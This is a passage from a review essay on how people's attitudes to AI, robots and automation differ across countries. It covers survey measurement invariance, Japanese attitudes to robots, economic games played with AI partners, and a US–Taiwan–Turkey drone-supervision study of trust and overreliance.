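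People agree more readily that something could happen than that it will, and the British are more worried than the Germans by a wider margin on the two statements with softer English wording. The American and French averages show the same pattern when compared with the German ones. Germans may also worry less about jobs for other reasons. But on the two statements with matching wording, the British are only 0.23 points more worried than the Germans, about half the 0.48-point gap on the full set.

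Consistent results across several analyses don't rule out this problem. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes to AI in 24 national samples. Its results barely changed when the analysis used only measures with enough valid answers in every country, but the paper states that such checks do not establish that the questions work the same way across languages.

People can understand the word "AI" differently. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports that respondents saw recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making as related but distinct functions of AI. Someone who pictures a camera that recognises faces may answer differently from someone who pictures a film recommendation. The ATTARI-12 instructions reduce this problem by first defining AI, and they mention robots as one place where it is found. Gillespie and colleagues instead asked most respondents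 about a specific use of AI, and willingness to trust it was ten points higher for healthcare than for hiring. If people in one country thought of doctors and people in another thought of job interviews, a question about unspecified AI could produce a gap of that size even if their attitudes were the same.

### Who joins the panel

Online panels in poorer countries over-represent urban and educated people. Suppose 80% of a country's graduates trust AI and 60% of everyone else does, and that graduates make up 15% of the population but 87% of the panel. The true national figure would be 63%, but the survey figure would be 77%. Researchers can give the few non-graduates in the panel more weight, but this works only if non-graduates who answer online surveys think like those who don't.

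*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared trust in an AI adviser among people from India and from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers recruited 302 Indians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 351 people from OECD countries through Prolific, two websites that pay people for small online tasks. The Indians were ten years older on average. Among them, 24% were women, compared with 58% of the OECD group, and 81% had studied mathematics, compared with 36%. After a simulated mission, the OECD participants rated the adviser 0.21 points higher on overall trust. When the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, the gap doubled to 0.42.

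People can also drop out of an average by declining to answer. In France 28.5% of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six military uses of AI that Jungherr and colleagues described, but only 6.6% did so in China. Those who gave no opinion on any of the six tended to see fewer benefits in AI. A French average based only on the people who answered therefore leaves out more sceptics than a Chinese one, and probably understates the difference between the two countries. (For their main models, the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.)

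### What equal questions require

Statisticians express these problems with a factor model of how a person answers one question:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $\eta$ is the person's true attitude, which nobody can observe directly. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including chance. Each question has its own $\tau$ and $\lambda$.

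A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers usually test this in three steps:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same questions group together in every country. If three questions about usefulness form one group in Poland, they should do so in the United States.
- *Metric invariance* means that each question also has the same loading everywhere, so a given change in attitude moves the answer by the same amount.
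- *Scalar invariance* means that each question also has the same intercept. Two people with the same attitude then give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

To see why comparing national means takes all three, average the model over everyone in a country. The $\varepsilon$ terms cancel out, and the difference between countries B and A is

$$\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A = (\tau_B - \tau_A) + (\lambda_B\bar{\eta}_B - \lambda_A\bar{\eta}_A)$$

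If the loadings are equal, the second bracket is the true gap in attitudes multiplied by $\lambda$. The first bracket is error. In the earlier example the true gap was zero and $\tau_B - \tau_A$ was 0.4, so the whole difference in scores was error. Equal intercepts alone do not make scores comparable either. Suppose the intercepts are equal and both countries average one unit above a neutral attitude of zero. If the loading is 1.0 in A and 1.3 in B, then B scores 0.3 higher with the same attitude.

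Adding 0.4 to everyone's score in a country does not affect correlations within that country, because people's order stays the same. Metric invariance is therefore enough to compare how strongly attitudes are related to another measure in each country. A study can test whether people with warmer attitudes accept more errors even if its questionnaire is too poor for ranking countries.

Even a scale that passes all three steps may mislead. If all its statements are favourable to AI and have equal loadings, and people in B add 0.4 to every answer, all the intercepts rise together. The data then look exactly as they would if people in B really liked AI more, so the scale passes the scalar test. Distinguishing the two cases would require statements worded in the opposite direction.

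### Tests on AI and robot scales

Researchers fit the model several times, adding an equality requirement at each step, and check how much the fit worsens. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1. By convention, a drop in CFI of more than 0.010 from one step to the next counts as failure.

| Scale | Sample | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
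| AIAS-4 | 1,041 people in Poland, the UK and the US | 1.000 | 1.000 (one loading freed) | 0.975 |
| Support for military AI, as one factor | 7,903 people in nine countries | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Support for military AI, lethal and non-lethal uses separate | Same people | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

The AIAS-4 reached metric invariance only after Talik and colleagues let the loading of "I think AI technology is positive for humanity" differ between countries. It then failed the test for scalar invariance, and they advise against comparing general attitudes to AI across the three countries. The countries' average scores show how such a comparison could mislead. On a ten-point scale, Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the four statements, but 1.3 points higher on "I think I will use AI technology in the future". Britons and Poles both averaged about 5.5 across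 the four statements, but Britons scored 0.36 higher on the statement about future use and 0.29 lower on "I believe that AI will improve my life". Recruitment may have contributed to the failure, since a research company interviewed the Poles online, while the British and American answers came from the scale's original 2023 study, which recruited its Britons on Prolific.

For military AI, Jungherr and colleagues found scalar invariance only when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, and then only barely, with a drop of 0.009. They treat the national averages as approximate and base their main conclusions on relationships within countries. *Why are some countries rich and others poor?* reports a failure of scalar invariance outside AI research, for a scale on how people explain inequality between countries. After such a failure, researchers cannot tell how much of a national gap is real,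 though some or all of it may be.

For other scales, research has mostly stayed within single countries. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, and some of them work poorly in translation:

- In Hungarian, one unfavourable statement had a loading of just 0.07, far below the usual minimum of 0.40, according to *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*.
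- The Malay version kept 14 of the 20 statements after a trial with 116 academics, as *Validation of the Bahasa Malaysia Version of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports.
- In Spanish, the original two-factor model had a CFI of 0.851, which rose to 0.926 after adjustments that *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* describes.
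- The Japanese version fits the original two factors satisfactorily, and the researchers behind *GAAIS-J* hope to test it for invariance across languages.

A Malaysian average over 14 statements and a Hungarian average over 20 are not on the same scale, even if each version of the questionnaire works well in its own country.

Separate teams translated ATTARI-12 into Korean, Polish and Romanian. Chemnitz University of Technology lists their papers but doesn't vouch for their quality. Juranek and Pochwatko analysed 332 people's online answers to the Polish version in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*. Even if a sample from one country shows that the questions belong together there, it can't show that a score of 3.5 reflects the same attitude in Poland as in Germany.

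Evidence on the NARS is thinner, although researchers have used it across cultures for two decades. Xia and LeTendre gave it to 54 American students and found that its questions grouped slightly differently than in earlier studies. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

### Remedies and their limits

Balanced scales cancel acquiescence but not a tendency to choose extreme answers. Favourable and unfavourable statements may also measure two separate attitudes, hope and fear, rather than opposite ends of one. In the Polish study, AIAS-4 scores correlated 0.83 with the favourable half of the GAAIS and 0.48 with the unfavourable half. That gap could reflect two attitudes or acquiescence, since people who agree with everything would produce the same pattern. Researchers can also easily lose the balance when they shorten a questionnaire. The nine-item version of ATTARI for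 large surveys contains only favourable statements.

*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions that all respondents rate before they rate themselves. Respondents might read about a nurse who follows an AI's advice on most cases but looks up the unusual ones, then rate how much she trusts AI. If respondents in country B rate her 0.4 higher on average than those in country A, researchers can subtract 0.4 from B's other answers. This helps correct for response styles and the reference-group effect, but only if people everywhere understand the story in the same way and judge the nurse by the standard they apply to themselves. Each vignette also lengthens the survey and must be translated.

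Researchers can make statistical corrections after collecting survey answers. When only a few questions draw different answers from people in different countries who hold the same attitude, researchers can let the intercepts for those questions vary by country and compare the national means that the model estimates from the rest. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) recommends this over comparing raw averages. A method called alignment extends the idea to many countries by looking for the set of national means under which most questions work almost the same way across countries and a few work very differently. *The Coronavirus Anxiety Scale* combined alignment with the standard tests for 21,513 people in 60 countries. But if a habit of agreeing shifts the answers to every question in the same direction, alignment counts the shift as a real difference in attitudes.

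Researchers can also leave out countries where the questionnaire doesn't work. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of trust in scientists, fitted its model to all countries together and then only to those that passed a check individually. The second approach gives a cleaner comparison, but it excludes countries that may be the most culturally distinctive.

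Behavioural measures do not use rating scales, so a habit of ticking high numbers cannot affect them. Agrawal and colleagues argue that general attitude scales give limited insight unless researchers combine them with a task. Their participants directed drones in simulated rescue and defence missions, and the researchers recorded whether they followed the advice of an AI or a human expert. The missions had no clearly correct choices, so the study could measure reliance on the AI but not overreliance. Unrepresentative samples and the translation of instructions can still affect behavioural results, and adding a country costs far more than it would in a survey.

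### Rankings built on too few studies

No adjustment can make a national average reliable when it rests on very little data. The supplement to one review of research on trust in AI ranks 36 countries by a trust score out of 100. Norway comes second with 79.5714, although the review includes only two Norwegian studies, compared with 146 from the United States. A mean of 5.57 on a seven-point scale, divided by seven and multiplied by 100, gives the same score. The reviewers present the ranking as "Cross-National Variation in Initial Trust Scores Toward AI" and give no margins of error.

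Suppose trust scores from different studies in one country typically vary by 10 points either way. The average of two studies would then have a margin of error of about 14 points, and Norway's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. The studies also concern different kinds of AI. Of the Indian studies, 14 were about retail and 3 about healthcare, compared with 5 and 24 of the American studies. India's lead over the United States, 69.5 to 61.5, may therefore partly reflect the difference between retail and healthcare. Spain is last in this ranking, but in the 47-country survey, which had at least 1,000 respondents per country, Spaniards scored well above the average for advanced economies.

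### National gaps that survive

A gap in survey answers is more likely to reflect a real difference in attitudes when it is too large for response styles to explain. If attitudes follow a normal curve, a response style as strong as the one estimated for Taiwan would raise the share of people willing to trust AI from 39% to about 44%. This increase would account for about 5 of the 18 points between advanced and emerging economies. The response style would have to be nearly 12 times as strong to raise Finland's 25% to Nigeria's 79%. The Taiwan estimate comes from one pair of countries, and Nigeria's urban, educated sample could account for more of the difference. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between Nigeria and Finland.

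A gap between groups is also more credible when it appears on questions worded in opposite directions. The Chinese respondents saw more benefits and fewer risks than the British did, so acquiescence cannot explain why they looked more favourable to AI.

Comparisons within each country are safer still, because a habit of rating everything higher or lower by the same amount cancels out when the same people rate two things. Agrawal and colleagues found that Indians rated a human expert's capability 0.24 points above an AI's, while OECD participants rated the human 0.52 points below the AI. A habit of giving extreme answers could widen these gaps but not reverse them. Changes over time, such as the fall in Japanese willingness to rely on AI between 2022 and 2024, are safer for the same reason, provided that the later panel recruited similar people.

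Small differences between countries are the least reliable evidence that attitudes differ. On the four-statement AIAS-4, Poles look fonder of AI than Britons on some statements and less fond on others. A gap of two or three places in a world ranking is not a good reason for an employer to check the work of one country's office more closely than another's.

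## Japan's reputation for liking robots

Japan is the usual example of a country whose culture makes people comfortable with machines. In 2018 the writer Thomas Ramge described robots as "enemies in Europe, servants in America, colleagues in China, and friends in Japan". Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* repeats the line but warns that research may not fully support it. The older nickname "Robot Kingdom" referred both to Japan's lead in industrial robotics and to a supposedly unique readiness to accept robots as companions (Sabanovic, 2014).

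If Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, and if liking machines leads people to trust them too much, Japanese users should be among the most likely to accept a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested the first condition repeatedly since 2005.

### Religion, fiction and industry

*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) describes three kinds of explanation for Japan's many robots, including religion and fiction. Shinto grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, and if a stone can have a spirit then perhaps a robot can too. Judaism, Christianity and Islam prohibit idols, and a believer may feel that someone who builds a humanlike machine usurps God's role. Japanese children also grew up with Astro Boy, a robot who fights crime and has human emotions, while Western audiences watched *The Terminator*.

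The remaining explanation is economic. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, and Japanese companies that automated tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. The government also hoped that robots would help care for an ageing population. These facts could explain why Japan has so many robots even if the Japanese feel no special warmth toward them. According to Sabanovic, critical studies of Japanese robotics say the idea that robots belong to the national culture comes partly from continuing government efforts.

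MacDorman and colleagues did not test any of the three explanations. They report that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, though none admitted to believing in it personally. A direct test would measure animist belief, or childhood exposure to robot comics, and check whether it accounts for differences between countries. Researchers have more often measured experience with robots.

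### What the questionnaires found

For *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave the NARS questionnaire about robots to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Most were students. The questionnaire has separate scores for attitudes towards interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions when interacting with robots. The nationalities differed significantly only on robots' influence on society, which worried the Japanese more than the others.

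In a later, larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from 467 people in seven countries. They recruited about half through universities and the rest through online forums for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

| Country | People | From Aibo forums (%) | Interacting | Social influence | Emotions |
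|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Chinese and the Germans about interacting with robots, but did not differ significantly from the Americans, British or Dutch. They had the most negative average on emotions, though only the difference from the Germans was significant, and only barely. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese worry about robots' impact on society as well as about the emotional side. The claim about society fits the 2005 results better than these, in which four of the other six countries had more negative averages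 than Japan on social influence.

Aibo fans were much more positive about robots than other respondents, and their share of the sample ranged from 24% in Mexico to 63% in the United States. Nationality still mattered after the analysis accounted for this, but the averages in the table partly reflect where the researchers recruited respondents.

In the table, countries with less negative scores on interacting tend to have more negative scores on emotions. The correlation between the two columns is −0.86, or −0.60 without the small Mexican sample. This may partly reflect differences in how readily people agree with survey statements. Researchers reverse the scores only for the three NARS statements about emotions, so people who readily agree will look less negative on that score and more negative on the other two. Japan's high emotion score could partly reflect a reluctance to agree with statements.

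Later comparisons with the Netherlands have not settled the matter. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, studied 669 Japanese and Dutch people and found that the Japanese gave more positive answers about robots.

### Associations measured by reaction time

MacDorman and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on what people chose to report, so they used the *implicit association test*, which is scored from reaction times. Participants sort pictures and words with two keys as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words presumably associates robots with unpleasantness.

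The participants were 237 academics at Osaka University and 479 at Indiana University. Since 95% of those in Osaka were men, compared with 52% in Indiana, the fairest comparison is between the men in the two groups.

| Men only | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-related experiences (index) | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Prefer robots to people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feel warm toward robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
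| Feel that robots are safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Implicit association of robots with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit association of robots with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese men gave slightly warmer answers on the questionnaire, but both groups clearly preferred people. On the implicit test, both groups associated pleasant words with humans more than with robots, to the same degree. Diana and colleagues likewise found no difference between Japanese and Dutch participants on their implicit test.

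The American men did associate robots with weapons a little more strongly. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that this may be because so much American robotics funding goes to defence. They also caution that the test can pick up associations people absorb from the news without endorsing them, so it does not reliably show what people think. Professors at two universities also may not resemble other people in their countries.

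### Does familiarity explain it?

Both of Bartneck's teams suggest that the Japanese may be warier than expected because they see more robots and so know their shortcomings. The evidence about individuals is mixed. Among the Aibo forum members, those who had played with an Aibo were *less* negative about interacting with robots and about robots' social influence, but people who like robots are also more likely to seek one out. In the Osaka and Indiana samples, people with more robot experience preferred robots slightly more, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.13, yet people who called themselves unfamiliar with robots felt warmer toward them. MacDorman and colleagues suspect that these people were picturing robots from films, while some of their colleagues were picturing laboratory equipment.

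In *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots*, Haring, Mougenot and colleagues (2014) compared Europe and Japan. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, they propose that differences in exposure to robots and in the technology's public image cause the differences in attitude. If so, current attitudes would be a poor guide to future ones in any country where people are about to meet many more robots.

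Attitudes can shift quickly when people meet an actual machine. Haring (2015), in *Perception and Acceptability of Robots in the First Time Interaction*, had 20 students in Japan and 22 in Australia rate a small humanoid robot called Robi at first sight and again after each of two sessions with it. The Japanese students initially rated Robi as less intelligent than the Australians did, but after one session they rated it as more intelligent. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance. The two groups liked Robi about equally throughout, and by the end the Japanese felt safer with it.

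In *Perception of an Android Robot in Japan and Australia*, Haring, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2014) found that Australian participants perceived an android that closely resembles a woman more positively than Japanese participants did. Kanya (2024), in *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction*, found that Japanese participants felt more discomfort than Austrians with a robot called SOTA. These studies are small, but they suggest that Japanese attitudes to robots depend on the robot.

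### East Asia is not one place

Recent surveys about chatbots and AI companions often find warmer attitudes in East Asia than in the West. In the largest, conducted in 2023, researchers asked 35,018 internet users in 35 countries whether they would let an AI teach their child, diagnose an illness, advise them on a minor mental health problem, or keep them company day to day. Dolan (2026), in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*, reports that people in the countries the researchers call Confucian-Asian were more willing than people in English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and that people in Nordic and Germanic countries were the least willing. Dolan also mentions a 2025 finding that East Asians had more positive attitudes than Westerners toward artificial companionship.

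This average for a group of countries doesn't show where Japan falls within the group, so it can't confirm Japan's reputation. Other evidence suggests Japan could be quite different from China. In the 47-country survey, China was among the countries most willing to rely on AI, while willingness in Japan had halved since 2022, even as excitement about AI rose in South Korea. The 35-country researchers also told Dolan that they could not formally establish that their questions worked the same way across cultures, and that agreeing to an imaginary AI doctor is not the same as using one.

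People in East Asia may even view robots less positively than people in the West do. A review of 50 studies suggests that people in Japan and Korea see more robots than people in the United States, Australia and France, but view them less positively. Haring cites a comparison in which Chinese participants were more negative about robots than Americans were. Agrawal and colleagues note that most studies of "East" and "West" compare only Japan and the United States, and that the few that include other Asian countries tend to have too few participants to detect a difference.

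### Playing for money against a machine

An experiment on cooperation provides better evidence that Japan is distinctive in some way. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, recruited through a website for small online jobs, with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one game once, for real money, with either another person or an AI. The researchers told those who faced an AI that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same role had.

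In the Trust game, the first mover can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate and let the responder decide. The responder then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish split of 100 for the responder and nothing for the first mover. A responder who picks the selfish split gains 30 points by exploiting a partner who has already taken a risk. In Japan, those 30 points were worth 60 yen, or about half a US dollar.

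In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, they get 30 points each. Both do better if they both cooperate, but each can earn even more by defecting while the other cooperates, which leaves the cooperator with nothing.

| Share who cooperated (%) | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
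| Trust game, first mover | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, responder | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The two countries differed most clearly among responders. Americans exploited a cooperative human 25% of the time and a cooperative AI 66% of the time, while the Japanese did so 34% and 44% of the time. Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma were in the same direction, but the difference between the countries in that game could be due to chance. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, Americans cooperated with 71% of humans and 54% of AIs, and the Japanese with 73% and 70%.

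Karpus and colleagues write that the exploitation of machines is "absent in Japan", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The ten-point gap among Japanese responders was not statistically significant, but by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they observed in Japan. The safer conclusion is that Japanese participants exploited machines less than American participants did, at least in the Trust game. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found reduced cooperation with machines in an experiment with both Japanese and American participants. The bias was smaller when the machine's virtual face gave a cue to its ethnicity.

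After each game, players rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese players were also angrier, more disappointed and somewhat less happy, though their happiness still averaged 5.1. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5) than an AI, while the Japanese felt about equally guilty about both. Response styles don't seem to explain the gap, because when both players had cooperated, the Japanese used the ends of the scale as readily as Americans did.

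Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the researchers measured it after the choice and treat the link as a correlation. They also suggest that people in Japan may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine watching, or may more readily imagine a human who gains or loses by the machine's score. The difference between the countries remained after the researchers adjusted for how religious people were. This doesn't support the religious explanation, but it doesn't rule out animism either, since someone can absorb an animist outlook without being religious.

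### Fair treatment and wrong advice

In *Cultural differences in exploitation of artificial agents*, a release from his university, LMU Munich, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. He reasons that a taxi programmed to give way will get nowhere if other drivers keep cutting in front of it. This is a plausible application of the result, although Karpus and colleagues caution that behaviour in these games may not carry over to real roads.

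A responder in the Trust game knows what the AI has done and how many points each choice will earn, and has no advice to evaluate and nothing to check. The game therefore doesn't show that Japanese passengers would be slower to notice a taxi taking the wrong route. Responders who treat the AI fairly knowingly give up 30 points, whereas people who accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI don't know that they are losing anything. The interests at stake also differ, because Karpus and colleagues deliberately studied machines that act as someone else's tool and set aside those that people use for their own purposes, which is where overreliance arises.

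The first mover's choice is closer to trust as Lee and See define it, because the first mover depends on the AI and could be hurt. A first mover who cares only about money should cooperate when the chance of a fair response is above 30/70, or about 43%. The AI responded fairly about as often as people did, which was 66% of the time in Japan, so cooperating earned an average of 46 points instead of 30. Most first movers were therefore right to trust the AI. Almost the same share cooperated in both countries, 79% of the Japanese and 78% of the Americans.

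The Japanese participants treated the AI more kindly than the Americans did, but they didn't expect it to behave better. Across both games, 57% of them predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 63% of Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. People who feel guilty about cheating a machine might also feel rude contradicting one, but the games couldn't test this because nobody in them had to tell an AI it was wrong.

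### Choosing among Japan's scores

Suppose an insurer uses the same AI to assess claims in its Tokyo and Chicago offices but can afford extra reviewers in only one of them. It would choose Tokyo if it went by Japan's reputation or by the Osaka academics' slightly warmer answers about robots. It would choose Chicago if it went by the NARS averages, on which Americans were less negative than the Japanese. The low Japanese willingness to rely on AI in the 47-country survey would suggest that Tokyo's main problem is rejecting good advice. The results for first movers in the Trust game would give no reason to prefer either office.

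There are so many scores that people who believe the stereotype and people who believe the opposite can each find one that supports their view. None of these scores measures how many wrong outputs people accepted. The reputation is also about a different kind of machine. People who grew up with Astro Boy may be fond of a robot with a face and a name, but the Tokyo office would be looking at a recommended payment on a screen.

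A single score is also risky to use when choosing among individual employees. Researchers gave the NARS to the same Japanese respondents twice. On the emotions part of the scale, where Japan looked most negative, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54, so a person's first score predicted their second only moderately well.

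## The drone-control experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, measured how much 360 students said they trusted automation, how often they checked a system's outputs, and how often they accepted wrong ones. In the studies of Japan, by contrast, people rated robots or played games with machines, and did not have to judge whether a machine's advice was right. The Turkish students reported the least trust in automation, but they checked the system's outputs least often and, after its first error, wrongly followed it more often than the American or Taiwanese students did. This contradicts the usual prediction that people who report less trust are harder to mislead.

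### Five drones and a target finder

The researchers tested 120 students each at the University of Pittsburgh in the United States, National Chengchi University in Taiwan and Özyeğin University in Turkey. All had gone to school in the country they represented, and none had controlled drones before. Women made up two-thirds of the American and Taiwanese groups and 79% of the Turkish group.

Each student supervised five simulated drones on a map and rerouted any that were about to collide or fly into a danger zone. Whenever a drone reached its destination, it sent back a blurry picture. The student pressed "Hit" to attack if they decided the picture contained a particular enemy target, or "Safe" to move on if they decided it didn't. Before deciding, the student could press "Check" to see a sharper picture after a three-second delay. After each decision, the screen showed whether it was correct.

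An automated aid, the target finder, put a coloured border around each picture. Red meant a target was likely, yellow meant there might be one, and green meant there probably wasn't. When the border was red or yellow, the aid also drew a box around the suspected target. A student who spotted a target in a green-bordered picture had to draw the box by hand before attacking.

For half the students, cues of every colour were right 80% of the time. For the other half, red and green cues were still right 80% of the time but yellow ones only 20%, which gives the average of 60% in the 2018 paper. *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) calls this the 20% condition, although that figure applies only to the yellow cues. Those cues were still useful, because a student who noticed the pattern could do the opposite and be right 80% of the time.

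Students filled in a questionnaire about automation in general, trained for 20 minutes, and then completed two ten-minute sessions. In one session, the drones flew twice as fast as in the other, so pictures arrived more often. After each session, the students rated their trust in the target finder. The researchers had told them that the automation was fairly reliable but not perfect.

### Dignity, face and honour

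Chien and colleagues chose these countries because two theories of culture place them far apart. Geert Hofstede developed the older theory, scoring countries using surveys of IBM employees from 1967 to 1973. His measures include *power distance*, which is how much people accept that power is shared unequally; *individualism*, which is how much they look after themselves and their close family instead of a larger group; and *uncertainty avoidance*, which is how threatened they feel by unknown or ambiguous situations.

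The newer theory, by the psychologists Leung and Cohen, classifies cultures by where people get their sense of worth. In a *dignity culture*, such as the United States, people judge themselves by their own standards and count on the law to enforce agreements, so they tend to trust strangers until given a reason not to. In a *face culture*, such as Taiwan, a person's worth depends on how others see them, within a stable hierarchy that makes everyone follow the rules. In an *honour culture*, such as Turkey, the hierarchy is unstable and people must defend their reputation against anyone who might take advantage of them, so they are slow to trust and quick to look for betrayal.

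The researchers predicted from these theories that Americans would start with the most trust in automation, and that Turkish and Taiwanese students would check it more than Americans would. They expected the Taiwanese students to keep relying on a faulty aid because they would treat it as an authority. They expected the Turkish students, after an error, either to stop using the aid or to take the longest to trust it again. This reasoning has a weakness, because the theories concern trust between people, and someone who has learned to watch for cheats may not distrust a coloured border.

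The students also didn't match their countries' profiles on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) reports the same students' scores on a questionnaire about those dimensions. In the table, the national scores run from 0 to 100 and the students' scores from 1 to 5.

| | Power distance: nation | Students | Individualism: nation | Students | Uncertainty avoidance: nation | Students |
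|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 1.73 | 91 | 3.48 | 46 | 4.18 |
| Taiwan | 58 | 1.96 | 17 | 3.21 | 69 | 3.55 |
| Turkey | 66 | 1.56 | 37 | 3.25 | 85 | 3.92 |

Of the three countries, Turkey has the highest national score for power distance, but the Turkish students had the lowest. The United States has the lowest national score for uncertainty avoidance, but the American students had the highest. The researchers suggest that age, education and experience with technology may explain the mismatch. The reference-group effect could also contribute, since a student who says she dislikes uncertainty may mean that she dislikes it more than her classmates do. Whatever the cause, Turkey's high national score for uncertainty avoidance is a poor basis for predictions about these Turkish students, who reported less of it than the Americans.

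### A trust questionnaire about smartphones

The team wrote its own questionnaire because researchers had developed the existing ones mainly with Western, and mostly American, respondents. According to Chien's doctoral dissertation on the project, *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (2016), the team started with 110 statements from eight earlier scales. After several rounds of testing, 18 remained. Nine measure trust in automation in general, before people use a system, and nine measure trust in a particular system afterwards. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

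The students rated their general trust in automation with smartphones in mind because, Chien explains, automated systems vary too widely for people to rate them all at once. A typical statement was that a smartphone provides sufficient information. (The version in the appendix of *Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), replaces "smart phone" with "decision aid".) The general scores are therefore weak evidence of how the students felt about drones, robots or AI.

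| Average agreement with statements about | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance at work | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Quality of the information | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Help with decisions and tasks | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| General trust (average of the three) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

All three differences in general trust were statistically significant, and their order matched the prediction about dignity and honour cultures. But three statements about the quality of a smartphone's information account for about three-quarters of the gap between the Americans and the Turkish students. Without those statements, the averages would be 3.52 for the United States, 3.32 for Taiwan and 3.36 for Turkey, and Turkey would no longer come last.

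Chien tested the questionnaire for measurement invariance and concluded that its average scores can be compared across the three countries. The tests in the dissertation cover only the loadings of the statements and the weight of each group of statements in overall trust, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. All 18 statements are also favourable, so a national habit of agreeing with statements would be measured as trust. Such a habit can't fully explain the results, because the Turkish students agreed almost as readily as the Americans that smartphones help their performance.

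The ratings of the target finder are better evidence because they concern the system the students used. The American and Taiwanese students trusted it about equally, and the Turkish students trusted it less. The gap was clear in the slow sessions, but in the fast sessions the differences were only borderline statistically significant.

### Checking and accuracy

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
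|---|---|---|---|
| General trust (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks per picture | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 82 | 80 | 76 |
| After the aid's first failure: | | | |
| Followed the aid (%) | 56 | 65 | 62 |
| Followed it and was wrong (%) | 33 | 34 | 45 |
| Decided correctly (%) | 53 | 55 | 39 |

In earlier research with a similar button, McBride and colleagues had treated not checking as a sign of trust. By that measure, the Turkish students, who checked least, would have trusted the aid most. Chien and colleagues report "exactly the opposite relation", since the two groups with higher trust ratings also checked more. They conclude that their prediction about Turkish vigilance failed.

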